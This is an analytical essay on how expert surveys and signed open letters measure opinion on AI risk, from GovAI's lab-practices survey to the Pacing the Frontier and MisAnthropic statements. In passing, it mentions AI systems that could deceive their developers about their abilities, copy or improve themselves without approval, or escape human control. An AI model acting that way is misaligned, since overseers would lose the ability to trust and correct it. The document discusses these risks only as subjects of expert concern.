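The practice in the last row is the only one that didn't get a majority, and that result depends on which answers are counted. The published percentages are consistent with 38 people rating it, of whom 16 agreed, 5 disagreed, 11 were neutral and 6 didn't know. Agreement is 42% among all 38, 50% if the "don't knows" are excluded, and 76% if the neutral answers are excluded as well.

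Respondents may also answer "don't know" because they don't recognize a term. A quarter gave that answer about "enterprise risk management", a business term for managing all of an organization's risks together. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many of them had never heard of it and say they should have explained it better. The item's average score of 1.0 excludes everyone who answered "don't know".

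The 51 respondents knew a lot about AI policy, but they were not a random sample. The organizers chose people by reputation, publications and position, and say they probably favored experts they already knew. Eleven of the 33 who agreed to be named worked at Google DeepMind. Others included Stuart Russell, Toby Ord and Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy. These are suitable people to ask which practices AI companies should adopt, but their near-unanimity is weak evidence of what the thousands of researchers who write papers for NeurIPS think.

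Lab employees were even more supportive than the others, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people from civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues find the differences between lab employees and the other two groups statistically significant. However, their test appears to treat each rating as a separate observation, although one person who tends to give high ratings could supply 50 of them, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Lab employees may also have agreed more readily because the organizers based some of the statements on what labs were already doing. On pausing development, which would constrain the labs much more, their average was 1.4 and everyone else's was 1.9, though this difference could be chance.

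All 50 statements recommended something. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. The list had no opposing statements, so the results can't show whether this happened. The organizers could have included a few, such as "AGI labs should release models without waiting for outside audits", to see whether anyone agreed with both a statement and its opposite.

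### When agreement has a cost

Schuett and colleagues think the abstract wording of their statements probably raised agreement, but call this "a feature, not a bug" because the list was meant as a starting point for more detailed standards. The statements gave no dates, so one respondent may have been thinking of the following year and another of the period just before AGI. Several used words such as "appropriate" or "sufficiently", which respondents could interpret by their own standards. For example, two people could strongly agree that labs should pause when capabilities become sufficiently dangerous, even if one would pause for a model that can help an amateur make a known toxin and the other only for a model that can escape human control.

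The statements also left out drawbacks. Someone who supports outside audits in general might reject one that would delay a release by months while a competitor went ahead. At a workshop GovAI held during the survey, the 21 attendees brought up many such drawbacks. Labs might give up profit for safety only if their rivals did too, cooperation between labs might break antitrust law, and a lab's own records of the risks it had found could be used against it in court.

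The scores give some indirect evidence that cost to companies affects support for a practice. The practices with the most support, such as risk assessments, let a company decide what to do with the results. A rule against deploying a model much more capable than any existing one would directly limit what a company could sell, and it had the second-lowest average score and the highest share of respondents who disagreed (16%). But respondents may have rated it low because they doubted that it would work or that anyone could measure a jump in capability, and nobody asked them to explain their ratings.

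Field and colleagues' interviewees showed a similar pattern, since almost all of them favored openness but they split over red lines. At the World Economic Forum in early 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favored slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which describes their exchange, proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what the main risks are and how best to address each one, and predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority. This prediction is compatible with 98% support for audits, because choosing the best method forces people to rank the options, while GovAI's respondents could agree with all 50 statements.

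Some surveys ask respondents to weigh a risk against a benefit. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a majority of the national security professionals surveyed saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. This is more informative than asking whether catastrophe is a concern, because respondents have to consider what they would give up. But "at or above" combines people who find the risk just tolerable with people who find it too high, and only the second group has a clear reason to change course. The respondents were also not AI researchers, and included retired generals or admirals and former senior US officials.

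Judging a trade-off also requires knowing how much safer a practice would make people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks. If business went on as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of having catastrophic results by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If people took practical measures against them, the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. These ratings would be a better guide to policy if the experts had also estimated the downsides of the measures.

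A survey could test this directly by asking a random half of respondents to rate a practice as GovAI worded it, and the other half to rate the same practice with a stated drawback, such as a six-month delay that foreign competitors don't face. If support fell from 98% to 90%, the consensus would be solid. If it fell to 50%, the 98% would mostly show that people support safety practices when no drawback is mentioned.

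### Predicting what colleagues think

Surveys of agreement can also show whether researchers know each other's views. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of more than 30 statements, then predicted what percentage of their colleagues would agree. The method comes from a similar pair of surveys of philosophers, whose organizers suspected that the received wisdom in a field rests on "what most people think most people think".

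Michael and colleagues got 480 responses and analyzed the 327 from people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 people were about 5% of those eligible. The scale had no neutral option, but people could say that a question was badly posed, that they knew too little or that they preferred not to answer. The percentages exclude these responses, which were under 20% on every question.

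| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Anonymous peer review is worth restricting early circulation of papers | 63% | 51% |
| Text-only tests can measure whether a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
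| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 31–38% |

The first row has the largest error in the survey. Researchers thought nearly half of their colleagues believed scale was enough, when fewer than a fifth did. A mistake like this can affect what people work on, since a student who thinks the whole field has given up on linguistics may drop a project that many reviewers would have welcomed. People who hold the supposedly popular view may also not bother to argue for it.

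Not every gap in the table proves that respondents held a mistaken belief about their colleagues. Respondents chose from five ranges, such as 0–20%, and the analysts counted each as its midpoint, so people who picked ranges at random would predict 50% on average. In the first four rows, the predictions are all closer to 50% than the real figures are, so some of the error could come from guessing. The last row is better evidence of a mistaken belief. Half of the respondents agreed, so random guesses would have been about right on average. The average prediction was 12 to 19 points too low, so respondents must have had a definite but wrong impression of their colleagues' views.

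The people who answered may also differ from the colleagues whose opinions they were predicting. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the field's professional association, and many people heard about the survey on Twitter. Only a very unusual sample would show 17% support for scaling if the true figure were 47%, but a gap of ten points could easily come from who responded. The 5% of respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors, averaging 21 percentage points.

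Researchers knew that they were divided over AGI. Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding its possible development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% thought that recent work was a significant step toward it. Respondents' predictions of these results were similarly split. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the field should use. A larger share, 73%, thought that automation could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nearly a quarter of respondents agreed with this but did not think that understanding AGI should be a priority, so researchers can be concerned about large effects without accepting the term.

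The most quoted statement was that it is "plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could ..." this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. The figure was 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority.

The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed, not a probability, and the words "plausible" and "could" make the statement easy to agree with. The statement also covers more than machines turning against people, so a researcher who worried that a faulty warning system might set off a nuclear exchange could agree without expecting AGI.

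Other parts of the wording probably reduced agreement. Some respondents said they would have agreed with something less extreme than all-out nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues consider 36% an underestimate of how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, since people choose the data, the design and where to use the system. Because some of the wording makes agreement easier and some makes it harder, the item can't be converted into a probability like those from AI Impacts. It does show that by mid-2022, before ChatGPT, a sizable minority of language researchers would not dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe of that size.

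Surveys about AI risk would also benefit from asking respondents to predict each other's answers. Bensinger overestimated how many safety researchers shared a high estimate of the danger, and the most worried participants in the XPT overestimated how worried the others were. Some of Field's interviewees suggested that academics keep quiet about self-improving AI for fear of ridicule. A survey could test this by asking academics what they think and what they expect their colleagues to say.

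### Doubts about scaling

Three years after the NLP survey, a broader group of AI researchers was still skeptical of scale. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 researchers had worked on it since the previous summer, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. According to The Decoder, 67% of the respondents were academics and 53% were in North America. Teun van der Weij reported on LessWrong that 19% worked at companies.

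Most respondents (76%) thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This fits Field's survey, in which only 27% thought that existing methods could do so. The 76% result concerns all current approaches, though some press coverage presented it as doubt about language models.

The 76% also did not necessarily think AGI was far away. Someone who expected a new method within two years could have given the same answer as someone who considered AGI impossible. In the University College London survey, less than a year earlier, 51% had agreed that AGI was inevitable, and a person could hold both views without contradiction.

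The AAAI survey also asked people to choose between two priorities. Seventy-seven percent preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. The word "acceptable" makes the first option hard to refuse, and many people who want to build AGI would say they want its risks to be acceptable too, so the question doesn't force much of a trade-off. A harder test would have been to ask how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk.

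The panel's members wrote that they had doubts because AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not keep learning after training, lacked humanlike memory for events, and were weak at reasoning about causes. The first reason is now much weaker. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, lists working coherently over long periods among the abilities of the best current systems, along with programming, mathematics and research. He thinks these abilities make recursive self-improvement, long an abstract idea, seem plausible.

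In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did not expect most of the panel to agree that AGI exists until 2050 at the earliest. *AI面临失控？*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that in September 2026, after OpenAI released its latest model, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. But Nvidia sells the chips that scaling requires, and few definitions of AGI would count a system that can't do most jobs.

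It may never be clear whether the 76% were right, because researchers could disagree about what counts as a "current approach". For example, AGI might arrive in 2029 from a neural network much like those of 2025, but with a new training method and a new kind of memory. Believers in scaling would point to the network and its size, while skeptics would point to the new training method and memory. Still, progress since March 2025 has given the skeptics less reason for confidence, and repeating the survey question would show how many have changed their minds.

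### Slowing or stopping

In a survey that Sandle covered in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This survey would be the most relevant to current policy, but only press accounts of it seem to be available. Without the original, readers can't check how many researchers answered, how the organizers found them or which answers they could choose from.

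"Slowing or stopping" combines two answers, much as "agree" combines "somewhat" and "strongly". The headline figure would be 55% whether 50% wanted to slow down and 5% wanted to stop, or 15% and 40% did, but a government would draw very different conclusions from the two results. "Slowing" also has many meanings. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for labs to slow down voluntarily until they agree on common safety standards, while the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for tools that would make slowing possible.

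When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 what pace of progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 35% chose slower than the pace at the time and 38% chose faster. If the new survey had similar respondents and a similar question, opinion has shifted sharply toward caution. But its respondents may equally have been people who were already worried, or may have had no option to choose faster progress. Until the sample and wording are public, the result is a reason to repeat the 2023 question, with separate options for slowing and stopping and a clear statement of whether other companies and countries would also slow or stop.

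## Statements written to be signed

Organizers of a joint statement need wording that the people they invite will sign, so they have to settle or avoid most disagreements before they publish the text. Survey organizers, by contrast, can publish their results even if most respondents reject what they propose.

### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes in unusual detail how its principles were written. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted to find out whether leaders in academia and industry had a shared vision for AI. Its staff compiled a long list of opinions from existing reports and condensed it into draft principles. They surveyed attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote it again and sometimes produced several competing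 versions of one principle. The organizers then asked all participants about every version and kept 23 principles, each with support from at least 90% of them.

That is a high threshold, but it applies to each principle separately. If a tenth of the participants rejected each of the 23 principles, the average participant rejected 2.3 of them, and everyone could have rejected at least two. The same few people probably objected to several principles, so many participants may have accepted the whole list, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many.

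The repeated rewording also favored principles that people could support for different reasons. One such principle reads, in part, "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI will be able to do. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed because he opposes unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger, because he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy supported the same principle because he thought safety researchers should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible.

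Some principles leave readers to estimate the risk themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for efforts against catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a billion can both accept this, although they would spend very different amounts. Another principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that recursively improves itself, but doesn't specify any. The list has collected 5,720 signatures. In an earlier count of 3,542, about a third of the signatories were AI or robotics researchers.

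### From a pause to a single sentence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's. It didn't explain how to compare the power of two systems, but it specified an action, a minimum length and a starting date, so anyone could later check whether the labs had complied.

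Such a specific demand is also harder to sign. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi recalls declining to sign the letter, which seemed deeply flawed, but being glad it existed. Thezvi now calls that reaction a mistake, because critics spent years using the letter to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if all such people had wanted that particular pause.

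In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for no specific action. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The center verified signatures by email or personal contact, which guards against forged names but doesn't show how each person interpreted the sentence.

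| Wording | What signatories could still disagree about |
|---|---|
| "Mitigating the risk" | Whether to do it through research, regulation, a pause, or building safe AI before anyone builds a dangerous kind |
| "of extinction from AI" | How likely extinction is, when it might happen, and whether AI would act on its own or as someone's weapon |
| "should be a global priority" | Who should act, how much they should spend and what they should give up |
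| "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" | Whether AI is more dangerous than these or less, and which deserves the most money |

Because of the first of these phrases, the heads of three companies could sign while their staff kept building more capable systems. The second contains no probability, so people with very low estimates of the risk could sign too. Most of the XPT's superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.38%, could have signed without contradicting themselves, since as a group they still gave AI the largest share when dividing money among possible catastrophes. Pat Hayes told Kruel that the chance was zero, so signing would have contradicted his view.

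The press release's headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about how large the risk is. The signatories had agreed only on its priority. A person can give two dangers equal priority while thinking one much less likely, for example because hardly anyone is working on the less likely one.

The Center for AI Safety also pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk effectively zero, so his absence is easy to interpret. Most other absences are harder to interpret, because the person may have refused, never been invited, needed an employer's permission, or agreed with the sentence but not wanted to be associated with the organizers.

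### Agreements between Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists can agree on more detail when a small group drafts the text together. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, senior researchers from China and the West meet for a few days and publish a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University agreed on five red lines: no AI system should gain undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, deceive its developers about its abilities, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

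These limits are much more specific than the sentence on extinction, but scientists could still disagree about whether one has been crossed. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. One scientist might say this crosses the first red line because the systems are helping to build their successors with little human help, while another might say it doesn't because people approved the whole arrangement.

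*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports a similar exercise on automated AI research. In a two-day workshop, 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and government reached "general agreement" on how such research could become dangerous, on two thresholds and on four recommendations. A group this small can negotiate a threshold, which thousands of signatories to a public letter cannot do, but its agreement is weak evidence of what colleagues who didn't attend think.

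The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 sets out priorities for AI safety research. It came out of an April conference whose participants included researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from leading AI companies. They sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. Rivals can agree on research topics fairly easily, since nobody has to give up a product or allow inspections. People who want superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want to ban it both have reason to want better tests. The Consensus leaves open whether to build more powerful systems before this research succeeds.

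### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so people could sign the statement and still want more capable AI for medicine or programming.

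The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* also quotes Prince Harry. Signature totals need some care because one count of 71,390 included 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected for the same petition.

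The first condition would give legal force to a consensus among scientists, but the statement doesn't define consensus. In the earlier example of government inspectors, organizers could report anywhere from 24% to 79% agreement from the same hundred answers. Suppose that 80% of AI researchers judged a particular design safe and the other 20% gave it a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Some signatories would call that a broad consensus and want the ban lifted, while others would want to keep it because of the risk the minority saw.

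Dean Ball, a policy analyst, criticized the statement for this kind of vagueness in an exchange that thezvi records. Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". A ban would need worldwide enforcement, and he thought an organization strong enough to provide it would be more dangerous than what the ban was meant to prevent. He also couldn't see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first.

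The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can establish that they care about something before they work out a plan, and asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, added that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that rules on child labor are far easier to carry out. He has a point, because inspectors could see children working in factories, but regulators would have to recognize a superintelligence before anyone had built one. This makes definitions more urgent, but it doesn't show that people should wait for them before speaking out.

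Ball also said he would not have objected if the signatories had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed, was surprised, because he assumed the drafters had added the conditions as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. Thezvi doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. Still, Kokotajlo's guess illustrates how a qualification that makes a text acceptable to some people can give others a new reason to reject it.

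### What AI company employees asked for

Nine months later Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did sign a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026. In it, employees of AI companies wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work, but did not ask for a ban or a pause.

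Comments that signatories left in *Pacing the Frontier* show how much disagreement each part of the request can accommodate.

| Wording | One signatory | Another signatory |
|---|---|---|
| "the U.S. government support" | Francesca Surraco (Anthropic) wants binding regulation now | Joseph Krisciunas (OpenAI) is deeply wary of how governments might use such powerful technology |
| "an international effort" | Michael Thiessen (Google) wants to work with China | Dylan Moore (OpenAI) wants the US to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |
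| "develop the technical and governance tools" | David Clyde (OpenAI) is afraid of every path he sees without a negotiated slowdown soon | Jeremy Hadfield (Anthropic) does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet |
| "deliberately pace" | Micah Carroll (OpenAI) thinks an indefinite ban may become urgent | Grace Atwood (Anthropic) wants more effort to go to safety, not slower research |
| "automated AI development" | Prakash Murugesan (Meta) thinks the risks of self-improving AI are already here | Joshua Achiam (OpenAI) does not know whether automated research is the right target, or the only one |

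People with different views on pacing could sign the same statement mainly because of the word "develop", which separates having the tools from using them. Dawn Song of Meta called deliberate pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary, but wanted to prepare for it before a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Lauren Deason of Meta asked for much more clarity on what pacing would mean.

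Anyone who thinks governments should never have the means to slow AI, or who sees no real risk of losing control of it, could not consistently sign. But the list of signatories doesn't show how many employees would vote for a slowdown today. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the language careful and slightly vague, and quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford as saying that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". The statement doesn't ask for a pause, but some signatories do want one. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Jacob Coxon, another signatory, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*).

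On the day of publication, *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 (47%) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 (about 5%) at Meta. These shares don't measure how worried each company's staff are, because the companies differ greatly in size and nobody has published how many people at each one were invited. Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) signed anonymously, which protects people who fear trouble at work but prevents readers from checking who they are or how close they are to the research.

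The international part of the request faces the biggest obstacle, because it would need the cooperation of both the US and Chinese governments. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Donald Trump rejected the idea because he wanted to stay ahead of China, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Both were responding to those calls, not to the employees' more modest request.

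### A coalition against one company

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement with a narrower target and even broader support. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said people must reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power" for a supposed greater good.

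The organizers published it on November 18, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports their charges, including that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February and that it presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. Readers can check these charges against the company's policies and filings, unlike a claim about extinction.

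The signatories include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its questions about extinction, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

People with opposed views could still sign the statement because its first sentence only describes what Anthropic warns about and what it does, not whether the warning is correct. A safety researcher can sign believing that the danger is real and Anthropic is adding to it, while an accelerationist can sign believing that the danger is imaginary and Anthropic is using the warning to obtain favorable rules. Advocates of open-source AI may object to the lobbying, and legal scholars to the concentration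 of power. The word "reckless" is harder for an accelerationist to accept, but it applies to the attempt to gain power and not directly to building AI. So the statement is evidence that people with opposed views distrust the company, but not that they agree about the dangers of self-improving AI.

### What a list of names can do

The organizers of these statements mostly don't present them as measurements of opinion. In the preamble to the extinction sentence, which AlterNet quotes in *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The organizers also hoped to make the subject more respectable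 to discuss, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*.

A signed statement can matter even if nobody learns anything new about AI from it. Suppose that 100 researchers all privately fear a catastrophe, but each will say so only if at least 20 colleagues do too. Nobody speaks, and everyone concludes that their colleagues are calm. If an organizer privately collects 30 signatures and publishes them together, the other 70 can speak as well. This scenario is plausible, since the language researchers surveyed in 2022 badly misjudged some of their colleagues' views. An anonymous poll could also correct such mistakes, but it wouldn't show who is willing to be named. Jeff Klingner of Google similarly argued in *Pacing the Frontier* that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the labs all see that the others want to slow down.

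The extinction statement does not seem to have removed the obstacle everywhere. More than two years later, Field and colleagues heard that people in universities still feared ridicule.

Vagueness helps these statements gather signatures, since fewer people would have signed a text that included a probability or a policy. It does harm when people use the signatures to support something more specific. For example, a politician who cites the sentence about extinction to argue for a licensing law is relying on signatories who may oppose that law.

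Critics also complain that famous signatories attract attention without adding knowledge. Three winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, signed the statement against Anthropic, and mathematical talent is little help in judging a company's lobbying. But some of the questions in these texts are not technical. Lawyers, religious leaders and the public have as much right as computer scientists to a view on how much risk a society should accept, or how much power one company should have. Prestige is most misleading when a statement makes a factual claim, such as that a disaster is likely, and readers assume that everyone who signed is an expert on it.

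Self-interest is a more serious worry for the statements that company leaders have signed. A warning that AI could end the world is also an advertisement for its power, and rules on AI may burden small competitors more than large ones. The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, asked for tools that could one day restrain their own employers, and many of them have little to gain personally from regulation. But their request requires no sacrifice from the companies now. It would be stronger evidence against self-interest if the same people accepted a specific, dated limit on their own company's work.

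The hardest objection to answer is that organizers don't count refusals. A thousand signatures could come from 2,000 invitations or from 50,000. Organizers could publish the number of people they approached, although this wouldn't help once a list is open to the public. A better remedy is to ask a random sample of researchers whether they agree with the same sentence. Field came close by asking survey respondents whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but nobody seems to have tested the wording of the extinction sentence or of *Pacing the Frontier* this way.

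### Documents that keep the disagreements

Experts can also write a joint report that records their disagreements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, has more than 100 contributors and reviews the evidence for governments without recommending policies. It records that some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of AI, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so great. A single sentence for everyone to sign would have had to leave out one of these groups or avoid the question. But a long report with several positions is much harder to quote, and readers can pick the position they already hold.

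The paper on an intelligence explosion that Hinton, Bengio and 20 others published in September 2026 falls between a report and a statement. Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, presented it as a warning from AI pioneers, and several of its authors had signed earlier statements, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. But it presents an argument whose steps other researchers can challenge one at a time. GovAI also words its summary cautiously, writing that "preliminary evidence suggests" automated research could compress years of progress into months or less.

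The argument depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, which Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) explains in some detail. The return can be read as the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the automated workforce grows in step with that efficiency, a return of r means that each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. With a return of 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer, so progress slows. With a return of exactly 1, the pace stays the same.

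The paper cites historical estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns to research in three areas of AI. On its simple model, each doubling would take 11% less time than the last at the lower figure and 28% less at the higher one. It calculates that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's speed would take about five weeks. This holds only if AI can do all of the research, returns stay as high as they have been, and shortages of computing power or data don't slow the work. The paper acknowledges that easy discoveries may run out and that training a leading model can take months however many researchers there are. It also acknowledges that some decisions, such as which line of research to pursue, are hard to automate because no quick test shows whether they were right. It finds no evidence that an intelligence explosion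 has begun.

Their proposals are more concrete than those in most signed statements. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, outside auditors to examine them, and governments to prepare for losing control of AI as well as for attacks and job losses. The company reports would provide data relevant to whether AI progress will accelerate or level off as automation increases. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on which is more likely, and warns that new data may not resolve the dispute because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI did half of a company's research and progress sped up only slightly, one side could conclude that the remaining human work was the bottleneck and would soon disappear, while the other could conclude that diminishing returns had already set in.
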